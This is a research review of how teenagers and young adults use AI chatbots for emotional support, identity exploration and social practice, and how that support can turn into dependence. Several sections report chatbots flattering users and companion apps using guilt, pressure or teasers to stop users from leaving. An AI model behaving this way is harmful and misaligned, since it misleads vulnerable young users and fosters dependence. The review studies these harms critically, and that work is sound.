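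Averaged over the 15 situations, LGBTQ+ participants were 8.5 percentage points less likely than the others to have used a chatbot. The researchers estimated a 95% probability that the true difference lay between 18.6 points lower and 0.5 points higher, so it was probably real but could be tiny. The gap was clearest for relationship advice. Still, 36 of the 60 LGBTQ+ participants felt positive about using chatbots, including only a third of transgender participants but nearly three-quarters of the rest.

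These numbers are weak evidence about teenagers, because nobody under 18 took part and only 17 of the 73 participants were aged 18 to 24. The comparison group had only 13 people, so two or three unusual answers could shift the result noticeably. People who do paid online surveys may also be more at ease with technology than most. The reasons are more useful than the percentages, and some probably apply more strongly to minors. An adult who distrusts chatbots can look for a therapist without telling the family, while a fifteen-year-old may need a parent to book, pay for and drive to the appointment.

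### Whether the first answer brings them back

The last step in the account, from one useful answer to repeated use, has the least evidence. None of these surveys followed the same people over time. But one participant in the Queer in AI survey gave a reason to return: her AI assistant already had her history, while a new counselor would have to hear it from the beginning.

RAND's figures suggest that many young people who seek mental health advice from chatbots do not do so regularly. Among those who had sought such advice, 65.5% did so at least monthly in the first survey and 42.8% in the second. These monthly users made up 8.6% of all young people in the first survey and 8.2% in the second, so regular use hardly changed. The growth seems to have come from people who asked a chatbot only occasionally. Some of them may have started recently, and the addition of "stressed" to the survey question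 may have brought in more occasional users.

In both RAND surveys, about 92% of users called the advice somewhat or very helpful, but most chose "somewhat helpful." In the first survey, 73 of 112 users gave that answer and 31 said "very helpful." RAND's researchers warn that these ratings may reflect the chatbots' tendency to flatter people more than the quality of the advice.

Surgo's results are less favorable and harder to reconcile. Vilcarino reports that 69% of those who had used AI for their mental health found it helpful. But MacPhee and Sgaier write that young people are not finding it helpful, that half felt neutral or negative about the support they got, and that one in three wished they had not used it. Timing may explain part of the difference. One participant felt a little better after talking to a chatbot but compared it to "putting a band-aid on a giant gash." Someone like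 that could truthfully say both that the chatbot had helped and that they regretted relying on it.

Neutral and negative experiences were more common among those who used AI instead of professional care. MacPhee and Sgaier take this as a sign that AI's limits show most when a young person has nothing else. Another possible explanation is that people without care had more serious problems to begin with. Still, 59% of users said their chatbot had encouraged them to seek professional or crisis services.

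People may also return to a chatbot that has not helped them much. In RAND's first survey, Black users had far lower odds than White users of calling the advice helpful (odds ratio 0.15), though this result is uncertain because only eight users in total said the advice was not helpful. In the second survey, Black users had higher odds of seeking advice at least monthly. If both results hold, a lack of other help might explain why Black users came back more often, but the quality of the answers cannot.

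## What kinds of support they report receiving

Young people who turn to chatbots for support mostly say chatbots let them talk about things they would hide from a person, explore who they are, get a second opinion and practice conversations. Their own accounts are the only evidence for most of these benefits, but researchers have also tested whether practicing with a chatbot improved the way autistic people talked to a human.

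### The interviews and the Character.AI study

*Young People's AI Use for Social and Emotional Purposes* (Figueroa, Lara Lombarde and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews and focus groups with 48 Americans aged 14 to 22. Participants used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support, relationship advice, help with social skills and questions about health. They liked the privacy, easy access, directness and personal advice, and often used a chatbot because they couldn't get help from friends, adults or professionals. Their main worries were dependence, bad or unfeeling answers, and damage to their human relationships, especially from sycophancy. Most kept this use secret from parents, friends and teachers.

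Hopelab helped with these interviews and also conducted its own with 30 young people, so some participants may have taken part in both. It deliberately recruited many LGBTQ+ young people and young people of color, and it chose 11 of the 30 because they already used AI for support. The interviews therefore can't show how common such help is.

For *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*, Blake, Carter and Velloso (2026) spent eight months observing Character.AI's official community on Discord, a chat platform. They analyzed 4,172 posts in which users introduced themselves, and 148 other posts by users who said they were under 18. Half of the introductions came from people aged 13 to 17, and a third gave no age, so minors made up about three-quarters of those who gave one. The researchers counted 27% of all users as nonbinary, but this included anyone who listed pronouns such as "she/they"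 or "any."

Blake and colleagues distinguish three purposes. Restoration means calming down or finding comfort, exploration means making up stories and testing limits, and transformation means working through experiences or trying out identities. They also describe seven types of character:

- Soothers comfort the user, for example before an exam.
- Narrators run a story with a whole cast.
- Tricksters go along with insults, absurdity and taboo jokes.
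- Icons imitate celebrities or characters from games and shows.
- Dark souls are troubled or cruel characters for emotional stories.
- Proxies stand in for people the user knows, such as an annoying sister.
- Mirrors are versions of the user.

A user might talk to the same character, such as a traumatized soldier, to write a sad story, have a good cry or work through something that really happened. Most of the young users changed characters as their moods and favorite shows changed, and few described a long relationship with one companion. But these were keen users writing in public, and they may have left out anything embarrassing. They hardly mentioned romantic characters, despite their popularity on the site. The posts also predate November 2025, when Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats.

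Similar themes appear on Reddit. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analyzed 3,930 posts relevant to teenagers and found accounts of comfort, recognition, identity exploration and practice for relationships, as well as harmful attachment.

### Talking without being judged

A teenager who is ashamed of a question can ask a chatbot and get a calm answer immediately. One girl told Hopelab that she asked chatbots about her body because she didn't feel judged by them. A young woman confided in a chatbot because her best friend sometimes treated her worries as a joke, and she never knew how the friend would react.

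One young Latino man preferred chatbots to therapy because they responded as if they understood his experience, though a chatbot has had no such experience. At least one user in Hopelab's interviews seems to have partly recognized this, remarking that ChatGPT "knows what you want to hear."

Young people on Character.AI tend to get comfort from familiar fictional characters. They made or sought out "comfort bots" for breakups, periods, moving house and exam nerves. One user who felt down talked to a character called Two, which told them to accept their problems, take care of their parents and talk to a friend at school. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) found that emotional support was the main reason teens gave for starting to use Character.AI. Some were in far more serious trouble, including one who had left school at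 15, seen many therapists and found no reason to keep going until they discovered the site.

Users report feeling relief and sometimes learning a coping technique. A young woman who was stressed at four in the morning asked a chatbot for help and learned the 5-4-3-2-1 exercise, in which a person names five things they can see, four they can touch and so on through the senses. Such advice does not always work. Another participant told Snapchat's chatbot that they were anxious and their heart was racing, and got a list of suggestions. They tried the breathing, but it didn't calm them down.

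Some users miss human company. A nonbinary teen told Figueroa that remembering they were talking to a chatbot sometimes made them sadder. Another nonbinary participant told Hopelab that ChatGPT was more thorough than people, but that people were better at warmth, honesty and closeness. They said that sometimes what mattered was "being close to somebody for half an hour."

Confiding in a chatbot may also make it easier to keep avoiding people. One young woman thought she might be more comfortable speaking up about her feelings if she could not "hide behind a robot." Hiding may be the safest choice for someone whose parents would throw them out, but it leaves parents who would have listened unaware that anything is wrong.

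Young people may be able to confide in AI without being judged, but that does not guarantee confidentiality. One girl who confided in AI told Figueroa she was always scared the information would get out, because she was putting it in writing and giving it to a company.

### Exploring an identity

Will Liem's interviews with LGBTQ+ teens show most clearly how a chatbot can help with questions of identity. One of the three teens he described to Groos was trying to work out where they fit among asexual and aromantic people, who feel little or no sexual or romantic attraction. They had taken online quizzes, but each one assigned them a label, which felt restrictive. They preferred ChatGPT because they could discuss the question with it, and because it asked them things they would not have thought to ask themselves.

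The teenager then talked to their partner about which labels might fit, and over time used those labels to introduce themselves to friends. Liem argues that exploring an identity eventually requires this step, which he calls "human witnessing." Unlike a chatbot, which has only what the user tells it, a partner or friend knows the person's history and can see them change.

Chatbots now remember earlier conversations, which weakens this argument a little, but they remember only the user's side of events. A friend might notice that someone looks happier since changing their name, even if that person never mentions it. A stronger objection is that some teens have no one around whom they can safely try out an identity. A girl whose parents would send her away for being gay can't try calling herself gay at home, and a private conversation with a chatbot may be as far as she can go for now.

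She may still find people like herself online. Most of the young people Liem works with say social media is one of their most important resources for questions of identity, because they see others living the lives they are wondering about. One said that relying mainly on AI would mean losing "the personality of the internet," such as the pictures of different queer people and bodies on an LGBTQ+ organization's website. Liem also worries that AI tends to settle on one answer when a teenager may need to leave the question open. But for the asexual teenager, the quizzes gave a fixed answer and ChatGPT kept the discussion going. The wording of the question probably matters a good deal, since "Am I asexual?" calls for a definite answer more than "What should I think about?" does.

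The second case concerns a bisexual Muslim boy who expected a backlash if he asked people in his community how he could be both. He asked on Reddit instead, and the replies were harsh. He then asked ChatGPT, which, according to Liem, gave him basically the same answers more gently. The gentler wording helped him accept a difficult reality instead of fighting it. Liem concludes that teens sometimes want help facing an answer they already have.

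If the two sets of answers were alike, ChatGPT added only a gentler tone. That helps, because people often stop listening when someone insults them, but a gentle tone also makes a wrong answer easier to accept. This boy's question had no single right answer. Muslims disagree about it, and a chatbot that repeats the majority view from Reddit may leave out the people who have found a way to live as both.

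The review *Artificial intelligence and immersive technologies for LGBTQ+ youth* (Shekarchi, Eleuteri and colleagues, 2026) describes an Israeli study that tested eight language models on Reddit posts by queer young people. The models scored higher than humans for being supportive and inclusive, but their answers were generic and could be unreliable for young people in conservative surroundings.

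Character.AI users explore identity through the characters they make. Some create copies of themselves, sometimes with special powers or exaggerated self-praise. One character was a "closeted transgender therapist," and Blake and colleagues suggest that a user could rehearse coming out with it. Other characters offered period comfort to transgender users, who may find little elsewhere that suits them. But users complained that characters fell in love with them despite being told that they were gay or asexual, or assumed they were female, which is little help to a teenager who came to the site to be seen as a boy.

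Autistic people use ChatGPT in a similar way to think about being autistic. *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* (2026) describes users who compared their traits with diagnostic criteria, looked for words for their experience, or felt comfortable with the chatbot's literal style. These conversations can help someone prepare for an assessment but can't replace one, because the chatbot has only the traits the user thought to list.

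### A second opinion

The girl in Liem's third case had plenty of support. She had close friends, and she estimated that at least a third of her school was openly queer. She had just started her first relationship with a girl, sensed some tension and wanted to know how to be a better partner. Her friends told her that she could do nothing wrong, so she went to ChatGPT for constructive criticism.

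Liem uses the girl's case to distinguish two kinds of bias. Epistemic bias is in the system. A model trained mostly on text by and about straight, cisgender people may give answers that don't fit a queer teenager. Relational bias is in the people around the user, whose prejudices or loyalties affect what they say, such as a father who thinks bisexuality is a phase or friends who are too loyal to criticize. The girl knew that ChatGPT was biased and used it anyway to avoid her friends' bias.

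His participants found the system's bias easier to deal with than a relative's, because they could reword a question or stop using the tool but could not easily change a relative's mind. These options help only if they notice the bias. When Groos asked ChatGPT to suggest strengths for job interviews, it offered gentle, soft qualities that she does not lead with. She noticed because she studies responsible AI, and she worries that a confused 14-year-old would not. A friend's bias can be easier to spot, as it was for the girl who could tell that her friends were simply being nice.

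Chatbots' sycophancy is a bias in the system, but it has much the same effect as the friends' loyalty. One girl in Figueroa's interviews called AI a "yes ma'am" chat that fed her delusions when she needed criticism. A young woman wanted to hear that she had behaved badly, but ChatGPT told her it understood why she had said what she did in the heat of the moment. Chatbots can also flatter users by blaming someone else. When a nonbinary participant described minor conflicts, the chatbot immediately told them that the other person was mistreating them.

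A young woman told Hopelab that she asked ChatGPT whether she was in the wrong in an argument, and that she chose it because it did not know her or the other person well enough to take sides. But ChatGPT had only her account of the argument, so if she left out an insult that started it, the response could not take that into account. Hopelab cites an experiment by Cheng and colleagues in which people who got personal advice from a sycophantic model became less willing to take responsibility and apologize.

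Second opinions seem more useful when the user can check them quickly. Before a tense soccer match, one boy's father told him to focus on the game, which didn't help. A chatbot gave him several ways to calm down, and he could try them to see which worked. The girl with the new girlfriend could also test her advice, though more slowly, by watching how her girlfriend responded. Someone who asks whether to break off contact with a parent can't test the advice this way, and a mistake may be hard to undo.

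### Practicing conversations

Some young people use a chatbot to prepare for a specific conversation. Hopelab's participants asked how to raise a difficult subject at work and how to word an email to a grieving friend. On Character.AI, a 14-year-old created "fake friends," a trio who leave the user out. Playing through such a scene could help someone find a reply or only make them relive the hurt.

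Blake and colleagues cite a Common Sense Media finding that 39% of teens had used social skills from AI in real life. The 39% is probably a share of companion users, since only 33% of all teens in that survey used companions for any social purpose. The figure also depends on teens recognizing where a skill came from. A boy who practices asking someone out with an app and then does it may credit the app even if he would have done it anyway.

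In *Assessing the Topics and Motivating Factors Behind Human-Social Chatbot Interactions*, a study of 59 Replika users of mixed ages, 14 had started using the app to combat loneliness, which often came from severe social anxiety or few chances to socialize. Four wanted to improve their social skills or understand themselves better, including an 18-year-old who hoped to become more confident. These reasons for starting don't show that anyone became less anxious around people.

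Many autistic users want help translating between autistic and non-autistic ways of communicating. *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* reports that 36% of the benefits it recorded involved this kind of translation. Users had ChatGPT soften blunt work emails, look for sarcasm in messages and script difficult conversations. The work emails suggest that many of these users were adults. A student who has ChatGPT rewrite every message may get on better with classmates without learning to write such messages, and will have no help when someone speaks to them in the corridor. For a student who finds each message exhausting, the help may be worth having even if they don't learn from it.

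### A trial with autistic people

The best evidence that practice with a chatbot can carry over to conversations with people comes from Noora, a chatbot built at Stanford University to teach sympathetic replies. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Improve Empathetic Statements in Autistic Adolescents and Adults* reports a test by Koegel, Ponder and colleagues with 30 autistic people aged 11 to 35. Half used Noora for about four weeks, while the others waited to use it.

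In each exercise, Noora presented a remark such as "My current job is too stressful." The user first marked the remark as positive, negative or neutral, then spoke or typed a reply. A language model judged whether the reply showed empathy and explained its judgment. If the reply lacked empathy, Noora also showed a better one that the researchers had written in advance. The target was ten exercises a day, five days a week.

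Before and after the four weeks, each participant had a 20-minute video call with a human, who mentioned at least three bad experiences and two good ones. The share of sympathetic replies rose from 17% to 51% in the group that used Noora and from 29% to 31% in the waiting group. With five experiences mentioned in a call, the Noora group's improvement is fewer than two extra sympathetic replies, but participants gave them to a person and in response to new remarks. In nearly all the final calls, the human did not know whether the participant had used Noora.

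The trial has several weaknesses. After a software fault, the researchers replaced the first ten people assigned to Noora with ten new recruits matched to the existing waiting group, so assignment was not fully random. The Noora users also started with lower scores, which gave them more room to improve. The human on the calls was a specialist with long experience of autistic people, and was probably easier to talk to than an uninterested classmate. Koegel and colleagues did not measure whether anyone made friends, and they did not retest participants months later.

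Human raters agreed with Noora's scoring 85% of the time. In one disagreement, a participant answered Noora's message about feeling stressed with "Sorry to hear that. Me too." Noora marked this wrong for shifting attention to the participant, but the raters thought it was fine. Many autistic people reject the idea that they are the ones who need to change, because non-autistic people misread them just as often. Koegel and colleagues acknowledge this view and say they designed Noora for people who want this kind of help.

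A second study followed three autistic interns aged 19 to 22 at a hospital. *Stanford scientists' AI chatbot helps autistic adults improve face-to-face communication, studies show* (Dolan, 2026) reports that they started using Noora at different times and that each improved soon after starting. One intern went from replying sympathetically about half the time to doing so between 75% and 100% of the time. The staggered start makes coincidence less likely, but the job coaches who tested the interns also recorded the results, so their hopes may have influenced the scores.

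There is little evidence on autistic teenagers. The Noora trial included them, with an average age of about 18 across both groups, but did not report their results separately from the adults'. *Implementation of generative AI for the assessment and treatment of autism* describes a controlled study of a game that improved how well autistic children recognized emotions, but the children were six on average and played with their caregivers. Neither study tested teenage problems such as group chats and dating.

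### When patience makes for poor practice

It is easier to start a conversation with a partner who never gets impatient. *From chat to change*, an article on conversational technology for autistic people, describes chatbots as a structured setting for practicing planning and organization, but leaves their effect on daily routines to future studies. A teenager who freezes when someone looks at them may at first be able to manage only a conversation with no face and no time limit.

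The same patience can keep the teenager from learning much of what they need to know about dealing with other people. If they take ten minutes to reply, talk about trains for an hour or ignore a question, the character on a companion app will usually keep the conversation going. A classmate would look away or change the subject, and the teenager would have to notice and adjust. In Scientific American's *Teens Are Flocking to AI Chatbots. Is this Healthy?*, the psychologist Elizabeth Englander accepts that companions may offer conversation practice, but argues that they won't teach a teenager what to do when a friend drops them for someone else.

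Getting used to a chatbot's patience may also make other people seem worse by comparison. One nonbinary participant told Hopelab that once they were used to instant replies from AI, they got really irritated when friends were slow to answer. Socially anxious young people often need to find out that an awkward silence or a refusal is bearable, and they can't learn that from a chatbot that never rejects them.

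Noora avoids some of these problems. It tells users when a reply is poor, and its exercises are about someone else's bad day, while companion apps mostly keep attention on the user. Koegel and colleagues ruled out open conversation because they feared that autistic users might trust a chatbot too much and become more isolated. The trial therefore supports using short exercises with corrections, but it provides little evidence about whether talking to a Character.AI friend improves anyone's social skills.

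It is less clear how much supervision such practice needs. In Scientific American's *For Autistic People, AI Companions Offer Promise and Risks*, Koegel emphasizes having an expert in the room to make sure the AI is building communication skills. Yet participants in the trial improved while using Noora on their own, with no further contact from the researchers until the four weeks were nearly over. This may be because experts had already provided much of the guidance by writing the exercises and model answers.

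### What "it helped" can prove

For some benefits, such as a girl feeling less ashamed after asking a chatbot about her body, the user's own report is the best evidence available. Her report is much weaker evidence that the chatbot has made her more skilled, less depressed or less isolated, because she can't know how she would have been without it. People also tend to look for help when they feel at their worst, and many would feel somewhat better a week later whatever they did.

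In a small study included in the review by Shekarchi and colleagues, 20 LGBTQ+ people aged 14 to 19 in rural parts of the United States used a chatbot called REALbot through Facebook and Instagram. They liked it, found it easy to use and exchanged an average of 49 messages with it, but their isolation and depressive symptoms did not change significantly. Their ratings alone would have suggested that the chatbot was a success. However, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement because it had so few participants and no comparison group.

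In *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika. They were lonelier than typical students but still felt well supported by other people. Many used Replika as a friend, a therapist and a way to reflect on themselves. About 30 of them (3%) said that Replika had halted their suicidal thoughts. People often cite the study as evidence that companions save lives, and Englander writes that Replika helped these students avoid suicide. Both claims are stronger than the finding, because most people who think about suicide never attempt it.

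The survey had no comparison group, so it can't show how many of the 30 would have stopped having these thoughts without the app. It also included only Replika users, and people whom the app had upset or hadn't helped were more likely to have stopped using it. The students used a product built on GPT-3, a much older model than those behind today's chatbots, which may respond better or worse to someone in crisis. The 30 accounts are a good reason to study those conversations, but they can't be used to estimate how many lives the app saved.

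## How support can turn into dependence

The same qualities that make a chatbot comforting can make it hard to give up. Dependence means use that a person finds hard to control and that damages sleep, study, relationships or mood. On Reddit, some teenagers describe how they went from finding comfort in a chatbot to depending on it. Experiments show that a chatbot's flattery, warmth and emotional goodbyes each make adults a little more inclined to return or keep chatting. The evidence is much weaker on how many young people become dependent and whether isolated ones are more likely to.

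### How a chatbot becomes hard to leave

Namvarpour and colleagues, at Drexel University, collected 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts about relationships with chatbots. They argue that users become attached because the relationship seems to go both ways: the chatbot's replies fit what the user has just said, it remembers a shared past, and its character seems like a person. The researchers paraphrased the posts to protect the people who wrote them, so the accounts below are not in the users' exact words.

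A chatbot's well-suited replies help most when someone is upset and alone. One user valued getting support without waiting for permission or an appointment. But friends are slower to answer and have troubles of their own. Another user wrote that the chatbot gave them most of what they wanted, and that it was now harder for real people to meet their expectations. Someone who feels this way has a reason to take the next problem to the chatbot too, and gets even less practice at asking a friend.

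A shared history with an AI companion makes it familiar and spares users from explaining themselves again. It also ties users to the company that controls the companion's memory and model. One user wanted a character's old wording, emojis and excited punctuation back. Another considered a character dead after an update changed its personality. One user copied old conversations into a new account to keep the same characters going, while another expected a copy on a different service not to feel like the same companion. One kept renewing a paid plan because losing access felt unbearable.

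Users can feel cared for because the character seems like a person. Characters who acted as mothers made one user happy. But the character can also seem hurt. When one user mentioned going away for a while, the character acted as if it was upset and did not want them to go. Another user felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, which they knew was not real.

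Knowing that a chatbot is artificial doesn't reliably protect people from becoming dependent on it. A user can dislike making a character sound sad without believing that it has feelings, and the comfort they get from it is still real. When one user woke up to find the site unavailable, they lost a way of coping and had a panic attack.

These posts can't show how common such attachments are, because the researchers' search favored posts that combined attachment with distress or overuse with recovery, and their instructions for choosing quotations prioritized dependence and difficulty stopping. The writers' ages are also uncertain, because a language model classified writers as 13 to 17 based on clues such as mentions of parents and exams. In a test on 1,000 posts, about 95% of its teenage labels were correct, but it missed 26% of the teenage posts. Most writers contributed only one post,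 so the researchers partly reconstructed the path from comfort to dependence.

The team's previous study, *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, examined 318 posts about Character.AI by users who said they were 13 to 17. It found a similar path, from support or creative play to strong attachment, with lost sleep, falling grades and strained relationships. But the researchers searched for words such as "addict" and "obsess," so they were bound to find many unhappy users.

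### Flattery and warmth

Experiments can show how a design feature affects people, although those on flattery and warmth used adults. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. They then had 800 American adults talk to a chatbot about a real conflict from their past. The chatbot either approved or disapproved of what they had done. People who got approval trusted the chatbot more and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions.

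In another of the team's experiments, people trusted a reply less if they thought AI had written it, but its approval still convinced them just as strongly that they were in the right.

The 13% figure reflects what users said they intended to do after a single conversation. The comparison also exaggerates the appeal of flattery, because the other chatbot told users that their behavior was wrong, and few people want to return to that. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, where they compared a sycophantic chatbot with one that offered several perspectives without taking sides.

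In their longest study, they randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal dilemmas with it 12 times over three weeks. All groups still preferred to take their problems to friends and family, but this preference was weaker in the flattered group than in the neutral group, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. The main reason seems to be that flattered users felt better understood. They were also slightly less satisfied with their contact with other people (5.51 points compared with 5.70), though they spent just as much time with them.

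In a separate test, 500 adults tried all three kinds of chatbot, unlabeled, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the flattering one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, not that its advice was the most useful. A company that gives users what they prefer may therefore end up with a chatbot that people rely on more.

Warmth can make a chatbot more engaging, but this effect may fade with use. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted a language model's internal calculations to make five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, simulated emotions and claimed to have personal experiences. In the first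 session, users rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points.

Yet people who used the warm versions felt an average of 6 points sadder when conversations ended. Sadness rose over the month in all groups, and faster with the warm versions. Most of the increase came in the last week, when everyone was about to lose access. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern that can lead to addiction in severe cases. A 6-point difference is far from addiction, and people are often sad when something pleasant ends. Very warm versions were also less appealing than moderately warm ones, so a company can't keep increasing attachment just by adding warmth.

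The topic of conversation affected people's reliance on the chatbot more than the chatbot's warmth did. Those who discussed emotional topics scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than those who discussed politics, while the warm versions raised reliance by only 2.7 points. Some of this difference comes from the measure, which included wanting to discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions. People assigned to discuss politics would have less reason to want that. Still, the result suggests that a teenager could also come to rely on a plain general-purpose chatbot if they mainly use it to talk about their troubles.

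The two trials give little support to the idea that a shared past is essential. Access to earlier chats did not make Kirk's chatbots more engaging, likable or helpful. Ibrahim's chatbots had no memory of earlier sessions, but users of the flattering one felt increasingly understood. However, a few weeks of short sessions may not create much shared history for users to miss. One of the Reddit users was so attached to a character's personality that losing it felt like a death.

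Neither trial tested constant availability. Participants talked in short, scheduled sessions, while a teenager can open a companion app at two in the morning and talk until school starts. The evidence that constant availability matters comes mainly from personal accounts like those on Reddit.

### Goodbyes and prompts to return

Many users say goodbye to a chatbot instead of just closing the app, which gives the app a chance to change their minds. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, researchers had a language model play the user on six apps. It exchanged four pairs of messages with a character and then said goodbye, 200 times on each app. The researchers counted replies that used guilt, curiosity, pressure or role-played restraint to keep the user there:

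| App | Goodbyes met with an emotional appeal |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps. Including Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, lowers the average to 31%. Flourish shows that a companion can let users leave without appealing to them to stay.

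The researchers then tested the appeals on 1,161 adults with an average age of 42. After 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, participants said goodbye and got either a friendly farewell or one of five appeals. Those who got the friendly farewell stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages. Those who got a reply in which Jessie said it wanted to tell them one more thing stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Those who got a reply in which Jessie begged them not to leave and said it needed them stayed for 42 seconds.

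Curiosity and anger explained much of the extra conversation, but enjoyment and guilt did not. Some people stayed to find out what Jessie wanted to say, and others to tell her off. The researchers also read 250 conversations that continued after an appeal, and participants replied politely in 43% of them. For example, after Jessie grabbed one participant's arm in role-play, the participant offered to come back after eight in the evening.

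These are large increases on very small amounts, and an extra 80 seconds does not make anyone dependent. In another experiment, such appeals also made people more inclined to give up the app. But a teenager who has talked to the same character for months may react differently from an adult who has just met Jessie. Guilt made no difference after 15 minutes, but Reddit users described feeling guilty toward characters they were attached to. An appeal at bedtime could also restart a conversation that lasts much longer than the ten extra minutes the experiment allowed.

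Apps prompt people to return as well as to stay. For instance, Rauh and colleagues found daily rewards in three of five popular apps. None of these experiments tested rewards or notifications, so it is unclear how much these features add to dependence.

### Heavy use and dependence

A teenager who spends two hours every evening writing stories with a chatbot may simply have a hobby. To tell heavy use from a problem, the earlier Drexel study used a common list of six signs of behavioral addiction:

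- The activity dominates the person's thoughts.
- They use it to change their mood.
- They need more of it over time.
- They feel bad without it.
- It conflicts with other parts of their life.
- They go back to it after trying to stop.

Some researchers object that such scales come from work on drug abuse, and that heavy use of technology is harmful only if it causes distress or interferes with daily life. By that standard, the storyteller is probably fine. But one Reddit user described using a chatbot almost every day while giving up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people. Another user's grades alone would not have shown that anything was wrong. They did well in several hard classes but took no pleasure in it, because they were thinking about the chatbot while the teacher spoke.

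The best national figures cover only a small part of how support can turn into dependence. In its 2026 survey of children aged 9 to 17, Common Sense Media asked the 1,032 who used AI how hard it would be to stop for a month. Among all users, 20% answered "somewhat hard" or "very hard," compared with 42% of daily users. Only 4% of all users and 11% of daily users chose "very hard." Zimmermann's *New youth research identifies signs of AI dependency* presents the results as some of the first data on dependency among the children who use AI most.

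The question does not measure dependence on companions. It covered every kind of AI, including search summaries and writing assistants, so a child who would miss help with essays counts the same as one who would miss their only confidant. It also asked children to predict how they would feel, not whether they had tried to stop or whether their sleep or friendships had suffered. Children would probably find it hard to give up many things they use every day. In an earlier survey by Common Sense Media, 18% of 11- to 17-year-olds said they often felt restless, frustrated or irritated when they could not go online or check their phones.

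Young adults also associate dependence with practical uses. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) surveyed young adults who used general-purpose chatbots. Their answers pointed to three causes of dependence, none of which requires emotional attachment: constant use, efficiency and handing tasks over to the chatbot.

Common Sense Media also asked whether children struggled to do homework without AI and whether they sometimes felt that AI understood them better than most people. Across these two questions and the one about stopping for a month, 29% of AI users gave at least one answer that the organization counted as a sign of dependency, but only 4% did so on all three. Feeling better understood by AI is the sign most relevant to companionship, and 11% of all AI users reported it, compared with 25% of those who had discussed their feelings or problems with AI.

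### Whether isolation raises the danger

A teenager's conversation with a chatbot gets interrupted when a friend calls, a coach expects them at practice or a parent notices that they look exhausted. A teenager without such people can keep talking all evening and has nowhere else to take the distress that started the conversation. The earlier Drexel study provides some support for this argument. Teens commonly cut back or quit after they recognized the harm, became more involved in life offline or ran into new restrictions on the platform. A teenager who has no chance of making friends won't have a new friendship to draw them away from the chatbot.

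The census results fit this argument too. Among AI users who found it very or pretty hard to make friends, 22% sometimes felt that AI understood them better than most people, compared with 8% of those who did not find it hard. The children who struggled to make friends were also more likely to have discussed their feelings with AI (48% compared with 31%), but if confiding in AI had the same effect in both groups, this would explain only about 4 of the 14 percentage points between them.

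However, the question compares AI with people, so a child whom nobody listens to could agree even if AI understood them poorly. *I am here for you* (2025) found that a chatbot that talks like a friend appeals especially to socially and emotionally vulnerable adolescents, but this does not show that they find it harder to stop using it. Most lonely children still prefer people. In the census, 14% of those who often felt lonely would take their feelings or problems to a chatbot first, compared with 3% of those who were hardly ever or never lonely.

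The trials with adults provide evidence against the argument. Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that flattery had a stronger effect on people with weaker social networks. But they gave everyone with a chatbot the same number of sessions. If isolation is dangerous mainly because nobody interrupts, isolated people would talk to a chatbot for longer, which the fixed schedule prevented. The trial suggests that isolated adults are not more susceptible to flattery in each conversation, but it can't show what happens when they can talk as much as they like.

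Isolation does not lead to dependence in everyone. In the Rithm Project's survey, LGBTQ+ respondents reported less dependence than others, although they more often had no one to turn to. The survey's most isolated cluster hardly used AI. The danger is more plausible for isolated teenagers who already confide in a chatbot every day. To test this, researchers would have to follow such teenagers for months while they used chatbots freely, and compare those who had someone to interrupt them with those who did not.

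## Whether companion use eases or deepens loneliness over time

Surveys usually find that young people who turn to chatbots for company are lonelier than those who don't. This gap, possibly a large one, would exist even if chatbots had no effect on loneliness, because lonely people are more likely to start using them.

Of 1,000 young people, 300 are lonely. Half of the lonely ones use a companion, and so do a fifth of the other 700. That makes 290 users, of whom 150 are lonely, and 710 non-users, of whom 150 are also lonely. The companion changes nothing for anyone, yet 52% of users are lonely, compared with 21% of non-users. The table adds two versions in which the companion does have an effect:

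| Effect of the companion | Lonely users (of 290) | Lonely non-users (of 710) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 150 (52%) | 150 (21%) |
| Relieves 15 lonely users | 135 (47%) | 150 (21%) |
| Makes 15 more users lonely | 165 (57%) | 150 (21%) |

In all three cases, users are more than twice as likely as non-users to be lonely. A researcher who surveyed these young people only once would see this difference but could not tell whether the companion had eased their loneliness, deepened it or had no effect.

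### One-time surveys of young people

Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed more than 16,000 young people in 16 countries. Those who used AI as a friend were lonelier than those who did not. According to Gault, the researchers could not tell whether the loneliness or the AI use came first, or whether something else explained both.

The other factor may be the lack of a trusted adult outside the family. In the Gallup survey, this lack stood out among respondents who had none of the kinds of friendship they were asked about, even after the researchers took account of country, gender, age, urban or rural surroundings and how well the young people got on with their parents. Although this finding concerns friendlessness rather than AI use, a teenager with no teacher or coach to talk to may be both lonelier and readier to confide in a chatbot. A survey would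 then link loneliness to chatbot use even if neither caused the other. Friendlessness may also come first, since young people often meet adults through their friends, such as a friend's mother.

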